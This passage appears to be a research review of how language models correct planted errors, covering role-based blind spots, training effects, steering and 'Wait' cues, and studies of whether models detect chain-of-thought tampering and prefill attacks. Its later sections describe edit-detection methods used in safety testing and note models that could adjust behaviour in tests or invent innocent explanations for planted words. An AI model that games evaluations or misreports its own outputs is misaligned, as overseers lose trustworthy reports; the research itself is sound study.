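The tested model wrote neither copy of the error, so the blind spot is not strictly a failure to notice its own mistakes. The copies differ in the marker that labels the text as the user's or the model's, and therefore also in position. A user's error comes before the model starts a new reply, while an error in the model's turn comes in the middle of one. Tsui acknowledges in the latest version that this design cannot vary the marker and the position separately, and limits the claim to "conversational role" rather than authorship. In the NeurIPS abstract, Tsui had claimed more broadly that models fail to correct errors in their own outputs.

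In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and Chiang (2026) present the same wrong claim, byte for byte, in several roles, including an AI agent's own thought, a user's message and a tool's response. User messages and tool responses both come from outside the model, so if models corrected the claim more readily in one than in the other, that would suggest the label itself has an effect beyond the distinction between self and other.

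In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that when models, including reasoning models, judge finished work, they often rate an action as safer or more correct if it appears in their own turn than if a user presents it.

If a model is lenient when reviewing its own work, a practical remedy would be to have it review that work in a new conversation, where nothing identifies the work as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces, including Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors to plant in each. For example, one error made a function for counting Korean business days treat Saturday as a working day.

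Song compared four kinds of review. In the table, precision is the percentage of reported problems that match a planted error, and F1 combines precision with the percentage of planted errors found.

| Review | What the reviewing model could see | Precision | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
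| New session with the original request | The request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Only the difference between review in a new session and the second review in the same session is statistically significant. Review in a new session found slightly fewer of the planted errors than a single review in the same session, but it also raised fewer false alarms.

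The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage for the new session over all three alternatives. Song then found that 92% of the error descriptions in one of the same-session runs appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, which made it impossible to confirm that they were the model's unedited output. Without that run, the advantage over a single same-session review is no longer significant.

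Song cites the self-correction blind spot as a reason to expect review to work better in a new session, but the result gives this little support. The model found about as many errors when reviewing work from its own earlier turn in the same session as it did in a new session. Unlike in Tsui's own-turn test, the user had asked for a review, and the model answered in a new turn. The result would therefore fit the view that much of the blind spot comes from being partway through a reply with no request to check it. However, the rating bias that Khullar and colleagues found also arises when the model answers in a new turn, so a request to evaluate does not remove every effect of role.

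Song's experiment is too rough to settle the question. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English. The program that matched reported problems to planted errors used Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings in English. Claude Opus 4.6 has an optional reasoning mode, and Song ran it through Anthropic's coding tool with default settings, so it is hard to classify the result as evidence about reasoning or non-reasoning models.

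## Where does the habit of self-correction come from?

Pretraining probably gives a model much of its ability to correct errors, and later training largely determines whether the model uses that ability without a cue. Partly trained models already fix some planted errors, and training on a few thousand reasoning traces removed most of the self-correction blind spot in one non-reasoning model. However, models learn to correct planted errors more easily than their own, which may help explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well.

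### Correction during pretraining

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning come later, in post-training. DeepSeek reported that reflection emerged in its models during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reflection begins earlier, during pretraining.

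The team, from Essential AI, used 40 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of the open model OLMo-2, all published by its developers. The checkpoints came from versions with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and had trained on between 38 billion and 6 trillion tokens.

For GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each correct solution as a short program, put an error into the program, and turned it back into prose. Some errors changed a starting quantity or a calculation, while others added a needless step or left out a necessary one. The researchers dropped the versions that still led to the right answer, which left 9,070 faulty solutions. The other five problem sets were BIG-Bench Hard, trivia questions, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, and two tests of predicting a Python function's input or output. In the main experiment, the researchers added "Wait," after the faulty text, and the model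 being tested continued from there.

In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model got at least one problem right. This is weak evidence, because each set has at least 605 problems and one lucky guess is enough. It is better evidence that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation spent on pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect straight line). On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.86 for explicit corrections and 0.01 for silent recoveries, so extra pretraining mainly added explicit corrections. One 7B checkpoint wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after pretraining on only 198 billion tokens.

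Pretraining also makes a model better at solving the problems, and Shah and colleagues count every right answer as reflection. Some of the rise may therefore come from models solving the problem again. The growth in explicit corrections is harder to explain this way, but the "Wait," in the prompt encourages the model to object. When the researchers removed it on the cleaned-up GSM8K problems, accuracy still rose with pretraining, mainly because models recovered without pointing out the error.

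They also compared the probabilities that the checkpoints assigned to a right and a wrong final answer after the same faulty reasoning. The wrong answer, which follows from the reasoning, was consistently more probable. This gap narrowed during pretraining and almost disappeared at some of the 32B checkpoints. A preference for agreeing with earlier text therefore seems to be present early in pretraining, and a model has to overcome it to correct an error.

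The checkpoints did worse on their own wrong answers. They corrected at least one of these answers in 154 of the 240 combinations. The questions were deliberately hard, since every checkpoint of the same size had answered them incorrectly.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) suggests how later training might build on this ability. The researchers derived a steering vector for backtracking using only activations from a base model, which has had only pretraining. A model backtracks when it abandons its current line of reasoning. Adding the vector made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model apparently already represents something relevant to backtracking, and reasoning training connects it to behaviour. The vector is also active in many other contexts, so it is probably not the only thing that controls backtracking.

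### What post-training data adds

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. People who write or rate example answers favour polished ones, so models see few examples of a mistake followed by its correction. To check this, Tsui counted seven correction markers, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in eight post-training datasets. In all five sets of ordinary instruction data, the median example had none, and at least 95% of examples had at most one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two large collections of text generated by reasoning models.

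These counts are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so length explains part of the difference. Words like "But" and "No" also have many uses besides correction. One exception to the pattern is s1K-1.1, the data used to train the s1.1 reasoning models. Its median was also zero, possibly because the count included the solutions but not the traces.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a non-reasoning model, with two passes over 5,306 short examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts. This reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%. The table shows its percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

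| Dataset | Own turn: before | After | User's turn: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6 | 61.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 36.3 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 29.5 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the blind spot shrank partly because the model got worse at handling errors in the user's message. If its accuracy on those errors had stayed the same, the final blind spots would have been 0.22 and 0.44, respectively. Most of the improvement is still real, because accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose sharply on all three datasets.

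More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, because the length limit excluded most mathematical traces. The model therefore probably learned a general habit of re-checking rather than new mathematics. It may also have learned to keep writing where it would previously have ended its turn. Tsui's results do not separate these two effects.

DeepSeek's distillation was similar but larger, using 600,000 reasoning traces. Across the 8B and 70B Llama models distilled from R1, the average blind spot was 84.1% lower than in their non-reasoning counterparts. But on SCLI5, the 8B distill corrected 46.2% of errors in its own turn, compared with 61.9% for Tsui's model, which was trained on fewer traces.

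Tsui calls the fine-tuning result causal evidence that training data produces the blind spot. The result clearly shows that fine-tuning on reasoning traces can remove much of the gap, but the gap could still have another cause. A more direct test would track one model through ordinary instruction tuning to see whether it becomes less likely to correct errors partway through a text. The Essential AI experiments stop before instruction tuning.

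### Steering with the role direction

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two turns inside the models. The conversational-role direction is the mean difference in activations at the last token of the error:

role direction = average of (activations with the error in the model's own turn − activations with the error in the user's turn)

This direction comes from comparing the same error in the model's turn and in the user's, whereas Phan and colleagues' critique vector comes from comparing faulty traces with correct ones. Tsui computed the direction on GSM8K-SC. When the error was in the model's own turn, Tsui subtracted a multiple of the direction at one layer, which should make the activations more like those for a user's error. For comparison, Tsui also steered the opposite way and along a random direction of the same length. The table shows percentage accuracy with a multiple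 of 3.

| Non-reasoning model and dataset | Own turn, no steering | Role direction subtracted | Opposite direction | Random direction | User's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 68.2 |
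| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 57.6 |

Subtracting the role direction raised accuracy in all six rows, and in four of them the controls stayed close to the unsteered accuracy or fell below it. The two SCLI5 rows are less clear. Qwen improved slightly more when Tsui steered it the opposite way, so its result is weak evidence about role. Llama's accuracy fell to zero with a random direction, so this kind of interference can itself be harmful. Subtracting the role direction put Llama 49 points above the random control but only 35 above the unsteered model.

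With stronger steering, at a multiple of 5, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K-SC reached 60.8%, but steering in the opposite direction also raised it, to 27.6%. Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 dropped back to 27.3%. At this strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had been a user's message.

That behaviour suggests the direction might represent "the previous message has ended and a reply is due" more than "someone else wrote this". Tsui's design cannot separate these two interpretations, as with the blind spot itself. Either way, the experiment shows that a small change to the activations can lead a model to correct errors it would otherwise leave alone.

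### What an appended "Wait" does

A much simpler intervention is to add a word or phrase after the planted text. Three teams tried this, with very different results.

| Team and models | Planted text | Added words | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui, 14 non-reasoning models | Wrong answer or faulty solution in the model's own turn | "Wait" | 30 to 61 |
| Yang and colleagues, R1 distills | Complete wrong solution, or full solution to a slightly altered question | "But wait, let me think again." | 15 to 34 |
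| Yang and colleagues, R1 distills | Other unhelpful openings | "But wait, let me think again." | 2 to 13 |
| von Recum and colleagues, nine reasoning models | One wrong step or false fact | "Wait" | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| von Recum and colleagues, nine reasoning models | Start of an unrelated train of thought | "Wait" | 7 to 21 |

The last two rows use the share of logic puzzles on which at least five of eight continuations were right, so their gains are not on quite the same scale as the others.

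In Tsui's experiment, adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% for errors in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%. With "Wait" added, the non-reasoning Phi-4 averaged 70.1% across the three datasets, almost the same as Phi-4-reasoning-plus without it (70.7%).

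The cue helped much less with the reasoning models that Yang and colleagues tested. Even after the largest gains, their accuracy with wrong solutions and full-length misdirecting traces was at most about half their accuracy without planted text. These models already re-check their work often. The problem seems to be that a re-check within a long, finished argument often confirms the argument, and another prompt to reconsider does not change that.

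Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested had little room to improve after a wrong step. Adding "Wait" early in the trace gained 0.9 points after a wrong step and 0.6 after a correct one, so almost none of the benefit was specific to errors. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came when the unrelated train of thought was early in the trace. Averaged over all seven kinds of change, an early "Wait" raised EXAONE-Deep-32B's score by 10.9 points and QwQ-32B's by only 0.3.

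Shah and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how the cue works. They compared three endings to the faulty text: nothing, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy with "Wait," closely followed this formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Here *e* is the share of continuations that point out an error after "Wait,", *a* is accuracy when the text includes an admission of a mistake, and *s* is the rate of silent recovery with no cue. Suppose a checkpoint points out an error 40% of the time, gets 60% right after an admission, and recovers silently 20% of the time. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. On this account, "Wait," helps only when it leads the model to point out an error, and the model then performs as well as it would if the text had included the admission.

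The "Wait" cue does not seem to work by changing the apparent role of the text. Tsui found that it shifted activations along the role direction only as much as steering with a multiple of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. Both models still improved substantially, so there are probably at least two ways to trigger a correction. But Tsui measured only one layer, and the cue could affect the representation of role elsewhere.

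A model can also correct an error without opening its reply with a correction marker. QwQ-32B began 72.5% of its continuations on GSM8K-SC with "Wait,", while Qwen3-32B in thinking mode most often began with "The" but still corrected nearly nine in ten of the errors in its own turn across the three datasets.

Tsui added the cues only to faulty text, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a non-reasoning model to abandon a correct answer. In older experiments by Huang and colleagues, reviewing an answer often made it worse, which suggests this is a real risk.

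### Training on planted errors

If examples of correction teach a model to correct itself, developers could perhaps produce them easily by planting errors in correct solutions. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by Wu, Kapur and colleagues, tests this idea, which comes from work on self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on perfect driving may drift out of its lane and be unable to return, so engineers shift the camera view during training and teach the model to steer back.

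The researchers used three small non-reasoning models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model on correct solutions only. For the other copy, a fifth of the solutions contained between one and four planted errors. One of these solutions adds 9,872 and 86,380 and gets 106,252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum of 96,252. The researchers trained the model to predict the last two lines but not the wrong one, so that it would not learn to make the error.

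This helped only a little. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and not at all for Gemma.

The models had learned to correct planted errors, but this skill mostly failed on natural ones, which were taken from the copy trained on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen flagged 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it flagged 100% of the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but its rate of correct replacement dropped from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of those failures, it flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again.

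The planted errors were not obviously unrealistic. The researchers took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and, for each one, drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step. The exact natural error appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. The difficulty of checking also cannot explain the failure, because checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one.

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between where they planted errors and where models actually go wrong. They planted errors at random steps, including many that the model would normally get right. At such a step, the model can recompute the result and find that it differs from the planted one. When the error is the model's own, repeating the computation that produced it may well give the same wrong number. The repeated wrong answers fit this explanation, although the researchers leave the exact mechanism open.

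Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model learns from its own attempts. If the model makes an error, detects it and reaches the right answer, training makes that whole sequence more likely, including the kind of check that worked. Wu and colleagues conclude that this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not run any reinforcement learning themselves. Their experiment shows a weakness in one supervised method on very small models, not that reinforcement learning is necessary.

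Learning from one's own errors and learning from rewards are separate ideas, and newer methods combine them in different ways:

- *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses supervised training on the model's own errors. It keeps the faulty beginning as fixed context and trains only on a new continuation that recovers.
- *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) has the model practise from the openings of failed attempts. The researchers report that this improves recovery from early mistakes.
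- *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) combines rewards with planted errors, placing one in the first step of some training traces.

Running all these methods and Wu's on the same model would show whether the source of the errors or the reward matters more.

Tsui's success with supervised training does not necessarily contradict Wu's failure, because the two teams tested different things. Tsui's 76.0% reduction was on planted errors, many of which the model could already correct when they came from a user. Wu's models also became very good at handling planted errors and failed mainly on natural ones. Tsui's training data also came from reasoning models and contained many kinds of re-checking, while every correction in Wu's data used the same phrase. Supervised training can evidently teach a model to use knowledge it already has,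 but that may not help when the model's own calculation is wrong.

### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's activations that passes from one token to the next. If *Jₜ* describes how a small change at one step alters the next, the effect over *T* steps is the product

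*F* = *J₁* × *J₂* × … × *J_T*

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When *F* is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow otherwise. The theory predicts a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. It also predicts that reinforcement learning pushes ρ below 1, and that a marker such as "Wait" works when its relative effect on the activations exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

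Petrova and Vejsiu report estimates that fit the first prediction. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both non-reasoning models, have ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22, with blind spots above 60%. A 7B R1 distill and QwQ-32B have ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots below 10%. Petrova and Vejsiu count the distill as evidence about reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained it by supervised imitation.

The theory has more basic problems. It assumes that the activations at each token equal those at the previous token plus an update, but a transformer, the design behind these language models, adds updates from layer to layer within each token. The proof also treats a model's own error as a disturbance and a user's error as fixed text, but in Tsui's test both are fixed text.

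The formula for "Wait" fails when ρ is 1 or more, which is the only range in which the theory predicts a blind spot. For Llama 3's ρ of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any marker should work. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is meaningless in this range. They check the formula against Tsui's 89.3% result using a ρ of 0.95, for which the theory predicts no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. The proof also derives an upper limit on the marker's effect and then presents it as a minimum.

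The reported data also raise doubts. The paper gives 64.5% as the blind spot across its four language models before any intervention, but its own figures for those models average about 36%. The 64.5% is Tsui's average for 14 non-reasoning models, and only one of those, Qwen 2.5 7B, is among the paper's four.

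## Can a model tell that its reasoning has been altered?

Models usually can't tell that their reasoning has been altered, and they rarely mention an alteration unless asked. Open-weight reasoning models detect edits only slightly better than chance when warned that there may be some, and no better than chance without a warning. Some Claude models can recognize text they didn't write, partly by its style, but how often they do depends heavily on how the question is worded.

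### Why it matters whether a model recognizes an edit

A model can catch the wrong overtime rate in Eliza's problem using only the question, but it can't tell that someone else put the error there without some estimate of what it would have written itself. An unfamiliar style or a word to which the model would have assigned a low probability might reveal the edit. Neither clue is conclusive, because models also produce odd phrasing and improbable words on their own.

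Planted-error tests rely on the model treating the altered text as its own. A model that detects the edit might check the text more carefully than it checks its own work, and its recovery rate would then overstate how well it normally corrects its own errors. In safety tests, a model could also infer from an edit what the evaluators are looking for and adjust its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, give this as a reason to find out whether models notice edits.

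### Detecting edits to a trace

Napa and colleagues found only one earlier study of this question, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*, an informal study that Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2025. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) The study tested R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500 problems. Napa and colleagues report that the models rarely flagged edits, but were more likely to notice one that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. Noticing such edits is weak evidence that a model can tell who wrote a line, since a line that contradicts the instructions looks wrong whoever wrote it.

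Napa and colleagues tested four open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The problems came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and the 2025 AIME competition. For the detection tests, the researchers altered a random half of the traces, so guessing would score about 50%. They warned the model that its reasoning might contain changes. In one version, the model received a finished trace and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether it had been altered. In the other, it received the first half of a trace and had to note any change while completing the reasoning.

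In a separate location test, they altered one step in every trace, told the model what kind of change they had made, and asked where the change was. The table shows the edits used in each test and the location results on MMLU-Pro.

| Edit | Detection, finished trace | Detection, partial trace | Correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant step | Yes | Yes | 42.5% to 89.5% |
| Delete one step | No | No | Under 10% |
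| Paraphrase one step | No | No | Under 10% |
| Delete the last half | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Paraphrase all the text | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Substitute another model's trace | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

None of these edits is meant to introduce a false step. An irrelevant step may still be true, and a deletion leaves only the model's own words. The results therefore concern whether models detect tampering and provide little evidence about whether they detect errors.

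Models generally detected alterations only slightly more often than chance, and the difference was often not significant. Even when half the trace was missing, most results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Detection was also poor when the trace was replaced with another model's, which is the most direct test of authorship here because nothing the model wrote remains.

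The models did no better when they had to report changes while reasoning, and some scores fell below 50%. Napa and colleagues suggest that models follow instructions less reliably inside a trace than in an answer, so a model might detect an edit and fail to report it.

In early experiments without the warning, models detected alterations no better than chance, and the researchers did not pursue that condition. This result is the most relevant to planted-error experiments, which normally give no warning. It suggests that open reasoning models seldom identify the planted text as someone else's, at least explicitly.

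The location results look better for inserted irrelevant steps, which Qwen found 89.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 42.5%. But the content of an irrelevant step makes it stand out, and the task already established that there was one to find. When the researchers inserted a step that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, detection in partial traces fell well below chance.

Qwen's success at locating inserted steps also contrasts with the modest detection scores. A model may notice that a step is out of place without concluding that someone inserted it. That would be reasonable, since unaltered traces often digress too. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in the models they tested, which recognized irrelevant reasoning when asked to but continued it when it appeared in their own traces.

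To test for self-recognition, Napa and colleagues repeated the finished-trace test with traces from other models, again altering half of them. A model that can recognize its own style should detect changes more easily in its own traces. On MMLU-Pro, no model showed a significant difference, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored higher on the other models' traces. This evidence against self-awareness of this kind is not as strong as the researchers suggest, because a model that can barely detect edits in any trace has little room to do better on its own traces. The models' poor detection of wholly substituted traces is more convincing evidence.

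### How the question changes the answer

Closed models might be better at detecting altered reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested eight models for prefill awareness with their questions of taste. Where they could not write in a closed model's hidden trace, they opened a visible thinking block in its reply and put the planted text there. After the model continued and answered, they asked it whether it had written all of its earlier text.

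They scored the replies by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of altered texts flagged + share of unaltered texts accepted) ÷ 2

On planted thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the altered texts and none of the unaltered ones. Its score of 67.6% is the average of its accuracy on the two groups (35.2% and 100%). Four of the other models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never flagged anything.

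In the standard question, the researchers named the "prefill attack", explained it briefly and asked for an immediate answer. In a comparison of different wordings, Opus 4.5 scored 72% with this question, slightly above the main result for the same kind of planted text. The score rose to 96% when the model could reason before answering. Without reasoning, the model scored 86% when given a longer explanation and a list of clues such as unfamiliar phrasing. It did worse than with the standard question when asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of an attack.

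A low detection rate can therefore mean that the model has the ability but the question did not elicit it. Warning Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation also raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points. The open models in the experiments by Napa and colleagues did poorly despite a warning, but the two studies also used different texts and questions, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference is due to the models.

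The higher scores also don't show that Opus 4.5 recognized the text while continuing it, because its continuation often gave it a new clue before the question was asked. In one case, the thinking block favoured saltwater, but the model then answered "Freshwater". When questioned, it cited this contradiction, which its own answer had created, as a sign of tampering.

### Style, content and stray formatting

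Wang and colleagues tested the effect of style by having other models reword the planted text without changing its argument. The tested model had written the original text on request. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude models, at least, seem able to recognize their own writing style to some degree.

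Rewording had little consistent effect on whether a model returned to its usual preference, which depended mainly on whether the planted argument opposed that preference. Across models, types of planted text and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. If the same holds for mathematics, a model could recover from a planted error without suspecting that it was planted. This is a guess, because the study included no planted mathematical errors.

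Models sometimes seem to recognize planted reasoning from cues that have little to do with who wrote it. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged planted thinking, 97% of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag. These explanations may not give the real cause, because one of the unaltered replies that Wang and colleagues print also contains a thinking block.

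GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim authorship of a coding transcript when the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these as evidence of tampering. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text.

Models seldom mention an alteration unprompted. The researchers gave 14 models conversations in which one of the assistant's turns had been replaced, and asked them only to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement. In one conversation's planted turn, the assistant boasted of identity theft and other fraud, and Opus 4.5 objected that it would not say such things. An objection like this may come from the content alone, since a model can reject a confession of fraud without recognizing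 anything about the style. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also reported that the ability to detect planted text was shallow, inconsistent across models and rarely spontaneous.

### A swapped word in the answer

A model's predictions can change after an edit even when its text gives no sign of the change. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open-weight models on simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe" or "lantern", and the model continued from the altered text. These substitutions were in answers, not reasoning traces.

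Cetoli measured how unexpected the next eight tokens were, using their surprisal:

surprisal = −ln(probability the model gave to the token)

All 19 models had higher average surprisal after a swap than in a normal answer, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.06 means that a typical token was about 6% less probable than in the normal answer, and a rise of 0.54 means it was about 42% less probable.

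Part of this rise might occur without any swap. The comparison uses the average over a whole normal answer, but the word after "the" is often a noun or an adjective, which may be harder to predict than most words. Cetoli acknowledges that a more thorough comparison would continue the unaltered text from the same point. Even if the swap caused the whole rise, the model might not represent the word as someone else's, because an odd word can make the following text less predictable regardless of who wrote it.

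Three language models classified the replies by majority vote. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been replaced. Depending on the model tested, 1% to 46% included a remark about an odd word, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, although some of these still gave the right answer.

When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. When models did explain the odd word, they often invented an innocent cause. Qwen 2.5 72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" and claimed it had meant to say "That's all!" Qwen 2.5 14B blamed a typo in the user's question, and Gemma 3 27B claimed it was being playful. In the experiments by Silver and colleagues, QwQ also blamed itself for a planted number.

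Even the 0.1% figure may be too high. Qwen 2.5 72B listed the days of the week with "Hammock" in place of Sunday and wrote that "hammock should be replaced with Sunday". The judges counted this as awareness of the swap, but the model was correcting what it called a typo. On the other hand, the program kept replacing "the" while models tried to explain themselves, which made it harder for them to report the swap clearly; one reply read "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

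The results are weak evidence about reasoning models in particular. The 32B R1 distill remarked on odd words in 42% of its replies, compared with 33% for Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. But the non-reasoning Qwen 2.5 14B and 72B reached 46% and 45%. Cetoli also ran every model with its default settings, which may not have turned on reasoning mode, and cut replies off at 256 tokens.

### Is the blind spot about authorship or role?

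The blind spot that Tsui measured must come from the role label and what comes with it, such as the text's position. A model's recognition of its own writing cannot explain the blind spot, because the tested model wrote neither copy of the error and any clue in the style appears in both.

A model can have a blind spot without being able to recognize foreign text. DeepSeek V3 had a clear blind spot in Tsui's experiments, yet it almost never flagged planted text when Wang and colleagues asked.

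Whether a model wrote an error itself could still affect the size of the gap. A Claude model might check a planted solution more closely if its style differs from the model's own, so the blind spot could be larger for errors the model wrote. A model might also be less likely to detect its own mistakes wherever they appear, which would lower its accuracy in both positions and could leave the ratio unchanged. Neither Tsui's test nor the tampering studies used a model's own errors, so they do not rule out either possibility. Steering along the conversational-role direction does not rule them out either, because that direction comes from the same comparison.

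## Do planted errors show how models handle their own mistakes?

Planted errors show whether a model will correct an error it can recognize, but they probably overstate how often models fix their own mistakes. In unaltered traces, reasoning models rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. These wrong answers mostly come from problems that are hard for the models, so some go uncorrected because the model lacks knowledge rather than because it doesn't check.

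### Why natural errors are different

An experimenter usually plants an error at a step the model would have got right, so the model assigns the error a low probability and can often catch it by redoing the step. A natural error is text the model itself generated, often because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

Planted errors therefore make self-correction look better than it is. Natural errors understate how much a model checks its work, because even a model that checks every line will leave an error uncorrected if it evaluates the incorrect step as correct.

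The gap can arise even when the model has all the knowledge it needs but finds some steps harder than others. Suppose that half the steps in a solution are easy and the model gets them right 99% of the time, while the other half are hard and it gets them right 60% of the time. If an experimenter plants an error at a random step, redoing that step gives the right result about 80% of the time. But about 98% of the model's own errors fall on hard steps, so redoing one of those errors works only about 61% of the time. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the rate is lower still. This may help explain why, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, training on a wide range of plausible planted errors did not reliably teach models to correct their own.

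However, planted errors may be harder for a model to catch than its own. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) located errors in traces by Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and measured the entropy around them, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Errors that started a new chain of mistakes were most common where entropy was both high and variable. A model might be more likely to re-check a step when it is uncertain. Planted errors can also be harder to catch if another model wrote the text around them, as QwQ Preview's low score on Llama's openings suggests.

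### Showing a model its own mistakes

Tsui tested three non-reasoning models on natural errors, using wrong solutions and answers the models had written for two public benchmarks. Tsui put each one in a user's message and counted how often the same model then reached the right answer.

The blind spot formula is not useful here because the sample contains only errors that the model left uncorrected, so the model's accuracy in its own turn is always 0%. Tsui instead reports the percentage of these errors that the model caught when they appeared in the user's message.

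| Non-reasoning model | ProcessBench mathematics | Same, without olympiad-level sets | RewardBench 2 mathematics | RewardBench 2 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.1 | 10.5 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.4 | 12.5 | – | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 10.8 |

Tsui's headline range of 4.3% to 10.8% leaves out the easier subset in the third column. All these rates are far below those for the planted errors in GSM8K-SC, where Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B usually reached the right answer when the error was in a user's message. The problems differ in difficulty, but selection probably matters too, because the natural sample includes only solutions where the model has already failed.

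Tsui treats the range as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. A model that also misses the error in a user's message may lack the knowledge, or may fail to use it there too. As with the blind spot, a successful fresh attempt would count as a catch. The sample excludes every error the model made and then fixed, so it cannot show how often models correct themselves.

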